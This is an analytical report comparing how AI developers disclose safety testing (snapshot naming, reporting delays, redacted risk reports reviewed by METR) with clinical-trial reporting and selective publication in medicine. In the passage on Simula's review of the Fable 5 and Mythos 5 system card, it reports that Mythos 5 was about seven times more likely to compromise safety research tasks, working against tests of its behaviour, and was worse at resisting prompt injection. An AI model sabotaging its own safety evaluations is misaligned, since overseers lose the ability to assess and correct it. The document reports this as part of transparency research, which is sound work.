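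Software developers reach DeepSeek's models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, and specify the model they want by name. The name "deepseek-chat" has worked since May 2024, but over 19 months DeepSeek used it for ten documented releases. DeepSeek announced these in its release notes, so customers who read the notes could track the changes. A customer who read one safety report and kept using the same name would have been relying on an outdated report within a few months.

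Abraham and Bucknall built a scorecard to find out whether outsiders can connect a safety report to the model they are actually using. It has 29 questions, and they applied it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. For each company they took the latest safety document and checked three things:

- whether it names the exact fixed version, or snapshot, that the company tested;
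- whether customers can still reach that snapshot through the API;
- whether it describes the tests well enough for someone else to repeat them.

They also looked for any public means of confirming that the model answering a request is the one in the report.

| Practice | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives models dated or numbered versions in the API | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
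| Compares safety results between versions | 6 |
| Lists which snapshot each general name currently points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the model in use is the one tested | 0 |

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 has detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but those are names for product lines. The API offers dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the card doesn't link its results to any one of them. OpenAI still had the highest total, 23 points out of 37, and Meta had the lowest, with 8.

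Anthropic came closest to linking its published results to the model customers get. It reported that it ran the evaluations for Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released snapshot, and it gives customers fixed names for its snapshots. But some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards, so not every number in the report describes the released model.

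Even a perfectly labelled report would leave the last row of the table at zero. When an API returns a model's name, customers have to trust the company that it is accurate, because nobody outside can inspect the model, its hidden instructions or its filters. In the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), one company stated that it had released the same version that went through the final round of safety tests, which is the right thing to promise, but outsiders have no way to check it.

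All nine companies fail the standard, which means that if one of them swapped its model, no one could tell from the public documents. This is not evidence that any of them did. The standard is also demanding, and because every company fails it, it can't be used to tell which ones are more careful. Abraham and Bucknall argue that it is achievable, and point to Replicate, which hosts other developers' models. Replicate identifies each version by a hash, a string of characters computed from the version's contents, so that any change to the contents produces a different string. An evaluator can record the hash and later request the same version. Using hashes this way would be an improvement, although the customer would still have to trust the host to run the version that the hash identifies.

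Another way to check is to repeat the published tests and see whether the scores match. Six of the nine companies have terms of service that could hinder this. Cohere bans benchmarking, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict using their services to build competing products. A company might interpret that restriction to cover testing it doesn't want. Cohere had the second-highest total on the scorecard, so a company can be quite open about its own results while discouraging others from testing its models.

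Chatbot users get less information than API customers, because none of the seven companies that offer both discloses which snapshot its chatbot is using at a given time. Eight of the nine companies keep a public change log, but they use it mostly for launches and prices, and only two flag changes that affect safety.

One researcher did all the scoring from public documents, and a co-author then audited the evidence. Abraham and Bucknall did not measure how closely two independent scorers would agree, so a difference of a point or two between companies means little. Scores of zero across all nine companies are more reliable, because the pair rechecked documentation, archived pages and appendices for counterexamples and found none.

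One proposal would require a new disclosure after certain changes to a model or product. A large shift in the model's abilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation, a smaller drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a filter would require a dated log entry. The numerical thresholds are only illustrative so far. Under such a rule, the reporting period would restart after release whenever the product changed enough.

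### Withheld results and the missing American figures

All of these researchers started with what companies had published, because no public register lists the tests that AI developers plan or run. If a developer ran 20 safety tests on a model and published only the 12 most reassuring results on launch day, SemiAnalysis would count the model as reported on time, and a reviewer of model cards might give it high marks for covering 12 subjects. Outsiders could not tell that the eight least reassuring results were missing.

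The same problem affects the trends. Reuel and colleagues found that developers were reporting less about bias. The developers may have been running fewer tests for it, or running as many as before and publishing fewer of the results. These failures would need different remedies, but readers can't tell from the published reports which one occurred.

Reporting lags are easier to study because release dates and publication dates are mostly public. Even so, none of these studies has a figure for American developers comparable to the Chinese median of 42 days. Reuel and colleagues recorded whether each report came out at the time of release or afterwards, but not how many days afterwards.

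Someone could assemble an American count from companies' release announcements and archived copies of their websites. The archived copies would help date cards that show only an update date. Abraham and Bucknall used the Internet Archive to look at companies' documentation one, three, six and 12 months before their scoring date. Those gaps are too wide for measuring lags, because a card that is missing from the six-month copy and present in the three-month one could have been published at any time in a period of about 90 days. A study of lags would need copies from every few days after each release, and a rule, fixed in advance, for which variants need their own report.

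## How many clinical trials report results on time

Nobody has yet counted how often American AI developers publish safety reports on time, but researchers have made several such counts for clinical trials.

### How researchers decide which trials are late

The main counts come from cohort studies, in which researchers select trials by fixed rules and check what happened to each one. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) started with all 316,342 trials in the American registry on 16 September 2019. They removed 294,817 that FDAAA did not cover, 16,650 whose results were not yet due and 666 that had permission to report later. That left 4,209 trials, about 1.3% of the registry.

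The researchers set each due date at one year after the primary completion date. If the registry gave only a month and year, they assumed the last day of that month. They counted a trial as reported once its sponsor had submitted results, even if registry staff were still checking them.

The hardest step is working out which trials the law covers. For trials that began before January 2017, which made up 79% of the group, DeVito and colleagues used the government's criteria for a "probable" applicable trial. The registry keeps some relevant information confidential, such as whether a trial is part of an application to the FDA for a new drug, and they excluded trials whose status depended on it. They settled doubtful cases in the sponsor's favour, so they are more likely to have undercounted late trials than overcounted them.

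Some trials may look overdue only because the sponsor entered the wrong date. DeVito and colleagues still counted these as breaches, because the law makes sponsors responsible for the accuracy of their entries.

### The American counts

*Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, by Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues (2015), was the largest early count. They used an algorithm to identify 13,327 trials that ended between January 2008 and August 2012 and that the law was "highly likely" to cover. Sponsors reported results within 12 months for 13.4% of these trials, and by September 2013 for 38.3%.

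Most of the trials behind the 38.3% figure had less than five years to report results, although that figure is sometimes called a five-year figure because the study period lasted about five years. The time available ranged from 13 months for trials that ended in August 2012 to more than five and a half years for those that ended in January 2008.

The 13.4% figure probably makes compliance with the law look worse than it was. Anderson and colleagues reviewed a sample and estimated that 45% of industry-funded trials did not have to report, compared with 6% of those funded by the National Institutes of Health and 9% of those funded by other government or academic bodies. Industry funded about two-thirds of the trials, so roughly a third of the whole group probably did not have to report. Even if every report came from a trial that had to report, still only about 20% of those trials would have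 reported on time, and only about 56% would have reported at all.

DeVito and colleagues had clearer rules to apply, because the 2017 regulations specified which trials the law covered. Of the 4,209 trials they studied, sponsors reported results on time for 1,722 (40.9%) and late for another 964, bringing the total reported to 63.8%. Sponsors had not reported results for the remaining 1,523.

The median reporting lag was 424 days from the end of the trial, or 59 days past the deadline. This Kaplan–Meier estimate accounts for the trials without results. Since 40.9% of trials had results by day 365 and half had them by day 424, about 9% reported in the first two months after the deadline. Those sponsors presumably meant to report and ran late. With longer follow-up, we would know more about the 1,523 trials without results, some of which had only just become overdue.

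Results from trials covered by the new regulations began to fall due in January 2018. DeVito and colleagues repeated their count every month from March 2018 to September 2019. The share of trials reporting on time levelled off in July 2018 and did not improve after that.

### The European count

The European Union has a simpler rule. Sponsors must post results on the EU Clinical Trials Register within 12 months for nearly every trial of a medicine registered since 2004, whether or not the medicine is approved. Most phase 1 trials are exempt. The European Commission issued its guideline in 2012, but it also applied to trials that had ended years earlier. Software delays pushed the final date for compliance back to 21 December 2016.

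*Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) found that 3,601 of the 7,274 trials due to report, or 49.5%, had results on the register in January 2018. This count includes trials that reported late, so it is comparable to the American figure of 63.8%, which also includes late results, rather than the 40.9% that reported on time.

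The European figure may also be too high. Of the 11,531 trials marked as finished in every country, 29.4% had no completion date, so nobody could work out when their results were due. Goldacre and colleagues had to exclude these trials, but found that only 22.1% of the otherwise eligible ones had results. If all of those had been due, the overall share with results would have been about 41%. A sponsor could keep a trial off the overdue list by leaving its completion date blank, although there is no evidence that any did so on purpose.

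Goldacre and colleagues searched elsewhere for the results of 100 randomly chosen trials that had not reported to the register. They found that 46 had results in a journal and five had them in less formal publications. About half of the missing results were therefore available, but a doctor would have had to search for them. Journal articles also vary more in what they include than the register's standard tables do.

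### Companies and universities, large sponsors and small ones

The 49.5% figure combines two very different groups of sponsors. Goldacre and colleagues found that companies reported results for most of their trials, while universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors reported hardly any. Sponsors with many trials also reported a far larger share of them than sponsors with few.

| Sponsors on the EU register | Trials due | With results |
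|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 4,837 | 68.1% |
| Non-commercial | 2,353 | 11.0% |
| 1–10 registered trials | 1,907 | 18.4% |
| 11–53 registered trials | 1,677 | 39.1% |
| 54–244 registered trials | 1,547 | 59.7% |
| 274–1,260 registered trials | 2,143 | 77.9% |

Some large drug companies had reported nearly all their due trials. Sanofi had reported 110 of 111, Johnson and Johnson 106 of 108, and Pfizer 161 of 168. The Charité hospital in Berlin had reported none of its 63, and the Medical University of Vienna had reported 8 of 166. But some universities did better than some large drug companies. The University of Dundee had reported 50 of 61, while Eli Lilly had reported only 41 of 86.

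In the United States, Anderson and colleagues also found that industry-funded trials were more likely to report on time, even though nearly half of them may have had no duty to report. DeVito and colleagues found that industry sponsors' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors, after adjusting for the kind of trial and other differences. Sponsors with the most registered trials had nearly 12 times the odds of those with the fewest. The US government had the lowest rate of any class of sponsor, reporting 31.4% of its trials on time, although it had only 194 due.

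Odds ratios are easy to misread. The odds are the share of trials reported on time divided by the share that were not. If small sponsors report 20% of their trials on time, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 12 gives odds of 3, which means 75% on time, a bit less than four times the small sponsors' share.

Industry's advantage in the United States was mostly in meeting the deadline. Companies' odds of reporting at any time were only 1.6 times those of universities, because companies submitted many results just before the due date, and those that missed it were then less likely than other sponsors to report at all.

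These comparisons do not prove that being large or commercial makes a sponsor report. Goldacre and colleagues suggest that smaller and non-commercial sponsors may not know about the rule, may lack staff to track deadlines, or may leave reporting to a researcher who has since moved on. That would explain why experience matters so much. This explanation also fits the figures for phase 4 trials, which study medicines already on sale. Only 31.8% of them had results on the EU register, compared with 60.7% of phase 3 trials, the large trials that usually come before approval. The gap disappeared after adjustment for the type and size of sponsor and other features of the trials.

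The leading AI developers are more like Sanofi than a university hospital, because there are few of them, they release models repeatedly, and they can afford staff to produce reports. If a law gave them a clear deadline, the 77.9% for the largest sponsors would be a better guess at their compliance than the average for all sponsors. But size does little without a duty to report. Alibaba and Tencent have plenty of staff, yet they are among the Chinese developers that, as a group, had safety results at launch for 1.1% of their releases.

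Sponsors of every size reported results less often for trials they had abandoned. The EU register had results for 30.9% of trials that sponsors had stopped early at all sites, and the difference remained after adjustment. The equivalent in AI would be a model that a company tested and then dropped.

### The newest figures

The FDA published its own figure in 2026, when it wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about missing results. Among trials that were past their deadline and very likely to be covered by the reporting requirement, it found that 29.6% had no results submitted, so about 70% had at least some. The FDA did not say how many of those results had arrived on time. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results, but the number of missing results doesn't show whether they were unfavourable.

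*Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) covers 6,763 studies linked to drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2024. On average, results became public more than a year after a study was completed. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Many Drugs Approved by FDA Based on Results of a Single Study* reports that this average rose from 682 days to 783.

Kaplan's average lag of 783 days is much longer than the 2020 study's median of 424 days, but the two aren't directly comparable. A few very late reports can pull up an average. An average also has to leave out studies that never reported, since they have no reporting date. And many of Kaplan's studies finished before the FDA had approved the drug, when sponsors could often legally defer reporting. A lag of 783 days may therefore be legal, though doctors still have to wait that long for the results.

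### Why the percentages are not a trend

Put side by side, the counts seem to show steady improvement.

| Count | Trials | On time | Reported at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, United States, to 2013 | 13,327 | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| Goldacre and colleagues, EU, January 2018 | 7,274 | Not measured | 49.5% |
| DeVito and colleagues, United States, September 2019 | 4,209 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
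| FDA, United States, 2026 | Not given | Not given | 70.4% |

Some of the improvement may be real, but the table can't show how much. The rise from 13.4% to 40.9% comes partly from a better list of trials, since about a third of the earlier group probably had no duty to report. By the time of the later figure, the law also covered unapproved products. Two counts of the same period can also differ. DeVito and colleagues mention a 2012 study by Prayle and others that found results for 22% of trials more than a year after completion. Compared with that figure, the 13.4% published three years later would suggest that reporting had got worse.

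Follow-up time matters as much for the last column. In the 2019 count, the first trials had fallen due in January 2018, so none was more than about 20 months overdue. The FDA gave no starting date for its group, which may include trials that have been overdue for much longer. Suppose sponsors always reported 41% of trials within one year, 64% within two and 70% within six. A count of trials that ended two years ago would give 64%, and a count of trials that ended six years ago would give 70%. The higher figure could look like progress, but the difference would come only from the longer follow-up.

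In the raw European data, older trials were slightly more likely to have results than recent ones. After Goldacre and colleagues adjusted for sponsor and other features, the trend reversed, and the odds of reporting were about 5% higher for each later year of completion.

Comparisons within one count are safer, because the rules stay the same from month to month. That makes the levelling-off after July 2018 better evidence about a trend than anything in the table, even though it covers little more than a year. The Oxford group still updates its list of overdue trials on a public website, the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*

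### Studies that companies owe after a drug is on sale

The counts so far cover the reporting of tests that have ended. The FDA can also approve a drug before important tests are finished. It may order the company to run a further study (a postmarketing requirement), or the company may agree to run one (a postmarketing commitment). This is the closest medical parallel to an AI developer that releases a model and finishes testing it later.

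*The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026), a KFF Health News investigation, describes slow progress on a safety study of Tavneos, a drug for a group of rare autoimmune diseases. FDA experts argued against approving the drug, partly because the manufacturer had supplied limited safety data. The agency approved it in 2021 and required the study, which was to last several years. By the autumn of 2025, the company had enrolled 21 of the 300 planned patients. Meanwhile, the FDA identified dozens of cases in which the drug had possibly or probably caused liver damage, one of the harms the study was supposed to look for.

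Two recent analyses give opposite impressions of how typical this is. Siebert and colleagues, writing in JAMA Network Open in July 2026, found that companies usually did the trials they owed. According to Al-Faruque's summary, *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026), they examined 370 drugs approved between 2016 and 2023, of which 59 had such obligations, involving 88 safety or efficacy trials. Companies had completed 76 of these trials (86.4%) by the end of 2023 and had published results for 67 of the 76 by the end of 2025. But in September, KFF Health News analysed FDA data and found hundreds of studies behind schedule, according to the republished version of its investigation, *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* (2026).

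Both analyses can be right, because Siebert and colleagues asked whether a company had finished a trial, however late, while KFF Health News asked whether a study was behind schedule. A trial that finishes three years late counts as behind schedule in the KFF Health News analysis until it finishes, and then counts as finished in the Siebert analysis. Siebert and colleagues also noted long delays, especially for studies in children.

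The two analyses also covered different studies. KFF Health News included medical devices. The FDA's list for drugs is far longer than 88 trials because it includes obligations set after approval as well as at approval, and laboratory toxicology studies as well as trials in patients, according to the FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drug and Biologics Firms* (2026). In the 2024 fiscal year, 1,147 of 1,636 open requirements (70%) and 307 of 386 open commitments (80%) were on schedule, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in medical regulation. The FDA's summary was that most were on schedule, but 489 requirements and 79 commitments were not, so the agency's percentage and a headline about hundreds of delayed studies can describe much the same situation.

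A list of open studies also makes companies look slower than they are, because studies leave the list once the FDA accepts them as fulfilled, and slow ones stay on it longer. Suppose companies take on ten studies a year, all due in two years. Nine finish on time and one takes ten years. At any moment the list holds 18 punctual studies and ten slow ones, eight of which are overdue. So 29% of the open studies are late, although companies finish 90% of their studies on time.

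"On schedule" has the opposite weakness, because a study can be on schedule without having produced any results. The FDA and outside researchers argued over this years earlier, and RAPS also covered the dispute. The researchers found that after five to six years, companies had completed 54% of the studies they had owed since 2009 and 2010 and had not started 20%. FDA officials replied that 88% of requirements were progressing on schedule as of 2015. They also objected that the researchers had mixed requirements with commitments and ignored justified delays, though even a justified delay leaves patients taking the drug without the study's results.

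Under accelerated approval, the FDA approves a drug on early signs of benefit and the company must confirm the benefit afterwards, so a late trial delays evidence of whether the drug works. Deshmukh and colleagues, whose study RAPS summarised, followed 177 of these confirmatory trials for approvals between 2012 and mid-2021. Companies missed the due date for 54% of them. Of the late trials, 24 had since finished, a median of 1.8 years after the due date.

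What a completed trial studied seems to affect whether its results are published. Siebert and colleagues found that companies had published 94.4% of completed efficacy trials but only 75% of completed safety trials. There were 76 completed trials, so a few more publications would change these figures noticeably, and the gap doesn't show that companies hid bad news. Still, anyone who agreed to early approval on the understanding that safety data would follow would want safety trials to have the higher publication rate.

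Outsiders can also struggle to find out whether a promised study is under way. *Study: Just Half of Postmarketing Commitment Trials are Published* (Mezher, 2019) describes research on commitments whose status the FDA must make public. The public information was out of date for nearly half of those studies.

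## What gets left out: comparing public reports with fuller records

Researchers can't tell from a count of overdue trials whether the missing results were worse than the published ones. To find out, they need to compare the public reports with a fuller record of the same trials.

The FDA publishes its reviews of all the phase 2 and phase 3 trials behind each drug it approves, and researchers can compare these reviews with the journal articles to measure how misleading the articles are. If there is no review, they can compare the articles with the plan that the sponsor registered before the trial. The plan contains no results, so researchers can tell from it that an article omits an outcome, but not what the result was.

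Selective reporting means publishing some results and leaving out others because of what they show. Sponsors can leave out whole trials, or individual outcomes from a trial they publish.

### Antidepressants in the FDA's files and in the journals

The best-known comparison concerns antidepressants. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013 with 74 trials of 12 older drugs, which Turner's group had studied in 2008.

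For each trial, they noted whether the FDA's reviewers considered it positive, meaning that the drug clearly beat a placebo on the primary outcome, and then looked for the matching journal article. They counted a trial as transparently reported if the article's conclusion matched the FDA's, but not if the trial was unpublished or the article presented a negative result as positive.

| | Older drugs, positive | Older drugs, not positive | Newer drugs, positive | Newer drugs, not positive |
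|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 37 | 37 | 15 | 15 |
| Published, in agreement with the FDA | 36 | 4 | 15 | 7 |
| Published, but made to look positive | 0 | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Not published | 1 | 22 | 0 | 6 |

Some of the figures for older drugs come from subtraction, using the total of 23 unpublished trials in *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*. The 2008 study classed 38 of the older trials as positive, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, also from 2008, but the one-trial difference hardly matters.

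A doctor who read every article on the older drugs would have seen results from 51 of the 74 trials, and 47 of those 51 (92%) would have looked positive. The FDA judged only half of the 74 positive. Missing trials account for about half of this gap, because 36 of the 51 published trials (71%) would have looked positive even if all 51 had been described accurately. The 11 misleading articles raised that share to 92%.

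Among the newer drugs, vilazodone is the clearest case of unpublished trials. The FDA had seven trials of it on file, two positive and five negative. Only the positive ones appeared in journals.

The only published article about two failed trials of desvenlafaxine was misleading. It combined their data and made the result statistically significant by handling patients who dropped out differently than the primary analysis did. Turner and colleagues pooled the same two trials using the primary results in the FDA's file and found no significant benefit. The article left the two failures out of its abstract and first reported them on the fifth page of its results section.

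### How omission makes a drug look stronger

Missing trials also distort estimates of how well a drug works. Researchers usually express the benefit as an effect size, the difference between the drug and placebo groups divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much patients vary). They then average the effect sizes of all the trials they can find.

Suppose a company runs ten trials of a drug, all the same size. Five find an effect of 0.5 and five find an effect of 0.1, so the average across all ten is 0.30. The company publishes all five trials that found the larger effect and one of the others. The average of the published trials is (5 × 0.5 + 0.1) ÷ 6, or about 0.43. Every published number is correct, but the drug looks more than 40% stronger than it does across all ten trials.

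The older antidepressants had an average effect size of 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, an exaggeration of about a third. The drugs still beat placebo in the FDA's files.

The exaggeration varied between drugs. *Adjustment for reporting bias* reports that effect sizes fell when researchers switched from journal data to FDA data, by amounts ranging from 10% for fluoxetine (Prozac) to 41% for nefazodone. Fluoxetine had no unpublished trials, so its 10% must come from how the articles presented the results. A rule that only required companies to publish every trial would not have fixed that.

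For the newer drugs the gap was smaller, with an effect size of 0.24 in the FDA's files and 0.29 in the journals. It disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved. Counting only those doses probably understates the gap, because the FDA approves doses partly on how well they did in the trials, so this excludes many of the results that companies have most reason to hide.

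Transparent reporting of negative trials also rose, from 11% for the older drugs to 47% for the newer ones. But all eight of the newer negative trials that were not reported transparently tested vilazodone or desvenlafaxine. The makers of the other two drugs, both approved in 2013, reported every trial accurately, including five negative ones. With only four drugs, a single company's habits can change the result considerably. New registration rules, lawsuits and bad publicity all came between the two groups of drugs, and Turner and colleagues could not separate their effects.

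The comparison is also limited to drugs that the FDA approved. Trials of drugs that never reached the market could be even harder to find.

### Switched outcomes

When there is no regulator's file, researchers can compare an article with the trial's registered plan. The COMPare project at Oxford did this for 67 trials published in five leading medical journals over a few weeks from October 2015 (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, *COMPare*, 2019). On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes in the plan and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added about five outcomes per trial without telling readers that these were not in the plan.

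This matters because some outcomes will look significant by chance. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% probability of looking significant by luck. The probability that at least one will look significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Researchers who can choose their main outcome after seeing the results will therefore usually have a significant one to report, whereas choosing it in advance would limit the probability of a false positive to 5%.

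COMPare accepted a new outcome if the article disclosed that it was new. Even so, the team found problems serious enough in 58 of the 67 trials to write to the journal asking for a correction. The journals published 23 of the letters. These journals were among the most prestigious in medicine and had already promised to follow standards for reporting outcomes, so making a trial's plan public was not enough to get editors to check articles against it.

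### Side effects

Turner's comparison of effect sizes covers benefits, but a safety report is mostly about harms. His group earlier found that articles on the older antidepressants often described serious adverse events incompletely and in ways that conflicted with the FDA's information.

*Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov and Published in Journals* (Riveros, Dechartres and colleagues, 2013) found a similar pattern in a broader comparison of 202 trials with results both in the registry and in a journal. The registry entries had complete information on serious adverse events for 99% of the trials, compared with 63% for the journal articles. Much of the difference is probably because the registry requires a table of these events, while researchers writing a journal article can decide how much space to give them. Some details may have been left out for lack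 of room, but whatever the reason, a reader weighing a drug's risks would not have them.

Companies can deliberately leave harms out of their reports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives the example of Merck, which obscured worrying data about the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market. *STREAM* cites this as a warning for AI companies, which also choose how to present the risks of their own products.

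### Unfavourable results take longer

Some results that seem to be missing are only delayed. Time-lag bias is the tendency of favourable results to come out sooner than unfavourable ones. The Cochrane review *Time to publication for results of clinical trials* pools studies that followed groups of trials until publication. In its latest update, Showell, Cole and colleagues (2024) found that trials with positive results were more likely to be published and were published faster. The original 2007 version included only two studies, in which positive trials took about four to five years to come out and the others about six to eight.

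A delay can mislead readers even if every result is eventually published. If ten trials of a drug finish on the same day, and the five favourable ones are published after one year and the five unfavourable ones after three, all the published evidence will be favourable for two years. Doctors will have prescribed the drug on that evidence before the unfavourable results are published. This is a good reason for a deadline that applies whatever the results.

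The same test for AI would need a set of results with their publication dates and some measure of how unfavourable each one was. Little such data exists so far. In the largest count, only 16 of 857 Chinese releases had late safety results.

### Anthropic's public and private risk reports

No regulator publishes files on AI models like the FDA's files on approved drugs, but outsiders have occasionally seen more than the public. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, a fuller record than the public received.

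In August, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses several of its models together. One section covers whether AI could speed up AI research dangerously. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, but did not believe AI had doubled its speed.

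METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

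In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for this risk.

The public version was not false, since Anthropic's best estimate was below two, but it left out the doubt. The doubt mattered because a reader would react differently to "no" than to "probably not, but it's close". This omission is milder than the one with vilazodone, where five failed trials were left out, but nobody could have found it from the public report alone.

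The same day, METR published a longer study of how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Most of the team thought that by October 2026 the models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, although a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. This figure and the one in Anthropic's August statement measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong. Anthropic estimated how much AI helped its research compared with having no AI, while METR compared the pace of progress in two periods, whatever the cause, and used later data. METR's evaluators attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, but treated that number as a subjective guess.

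### What Anthropic redacted, and its response

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers can check only part of METR's reasoning. Anthropic told the evaluators that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

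Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic did not immediately comment on the findings when the Associated Press asked. But Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but thought it hard to say by how much. He also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster.

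Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the official review. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that she thought, based on METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On 10 November Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models rather than observations of current ones, so it did not concede that the August report was wrong.

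McCandlish's defence is hard to dismiss, because publishing evidence that includes methods for building stronger models faster could increase the risk that METR is trying to assess. A drug company's trial results carry no comparable danger. But a company could use the same argument to withhold evidence that is merely embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell which kind a given redaction hides.

METR reduced this problem by negotiating the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Its readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, while a doctor reading about vilazodone in the journals would not have known that five trials were missing. But METR's readers still cannot calculate the size of the distortion the way Turner did for the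 drug trials.

METR also depends on the companies it examines. It takes no payment for its work, but AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic could decline individual requests for data, and METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models. The law requires companies to give the FDA their trial data, whereas METR got its data because Anthropic invited it to do the review. That speaks well of Anthropic, but a company with more to hide could choose not to invite a reviewer.

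The terms have varied between reviews. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of another part of the August report. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes, which did not affect their conclusions.

An earlier review by METR (2026) found a more ordinary mistake in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The report used a survey of some Anthropic staff on whether the company's model could automate research, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The survey was so small that one answer could matter, but METR was more concerned about the argument as a whole, because it judged the evidence in the report too weak to support the conclusion that the risk was very low. METR still accepted that conclusion because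 of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Checking only the conclusion of a safety report is therefore not enough, since a company that reaches the right conclusion with a poor argument may reach a wrong one next time.

### Comparing one system card with another

Most outsiders can't read a private version, but they can compare a company's latest report with its earlier ones. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, did this for the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers did not test the models themselves.

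Their sharpest criticism concerns emphasis. The card includes the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning it worked against attempts to test its behaviour. The model had also got worse at resisting prompt injection and at handling conversations about self-harm. Anthropic disclosed all of this, but "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", as Simula puts it. Similarly, the bad results in the desvenlafaxine article don't appear until the fifth page.

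The seriousness of the sevenfold increase depends on the starting rate. A rise from 0.1% to 0.7% of tasks would be less alarming than one from 10% to 70%. Deciding whether a headline is too reassuring also takes judgement, unlike establishing that a trial is missing.

The comparison over time showed more firmly that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, which is when a model has seen test questions during training and so gets an inflated score. An outsider can spot such a change by comparing an older card with a newer one, but only if the company used to publish the information.

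Simula also found comparable declines in safety in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. It found that Anthropic still gave more information than either rival about contamination and about how its models compared with competitors'. But outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results, because those results depended on private tests, very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use.

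A second set of results for the same test would help, but rarely exists. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models in *EVALUATION CARDS*. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-test pairs. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. Some of these differences probably come from innocent variations in how people ran the test, but this would be hard to check because 96.5% of the results lacked at least one detail needed to repeat them.

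### Registering a test plan

A registered plan would give outsiders a fuller record without requiring developers to hand over private results. If a developer listed 20 safety tests in a dated public plan and then published only 12, anyone could see that eight were missing and ask why.

Turner and colleagues say the FDA's files are reliable because the agency receives a trial's protocol before the trial begins, so a company can't later hide that the trial existed or switch its main outcome. Journals usually receive a study only after the results are in, when the results can sway both authors and editors.

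*STREAM (ChemBio)* applies part of this idea to AI. Two items on its checklist for chemical and biological tests are especially useful against selective reporting. Developers should state what scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. They should also state what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. If a developer has committed to treating a score above 60% as a warning, it can't easily dismiss the test as not very meaningful after its model scores 65%.

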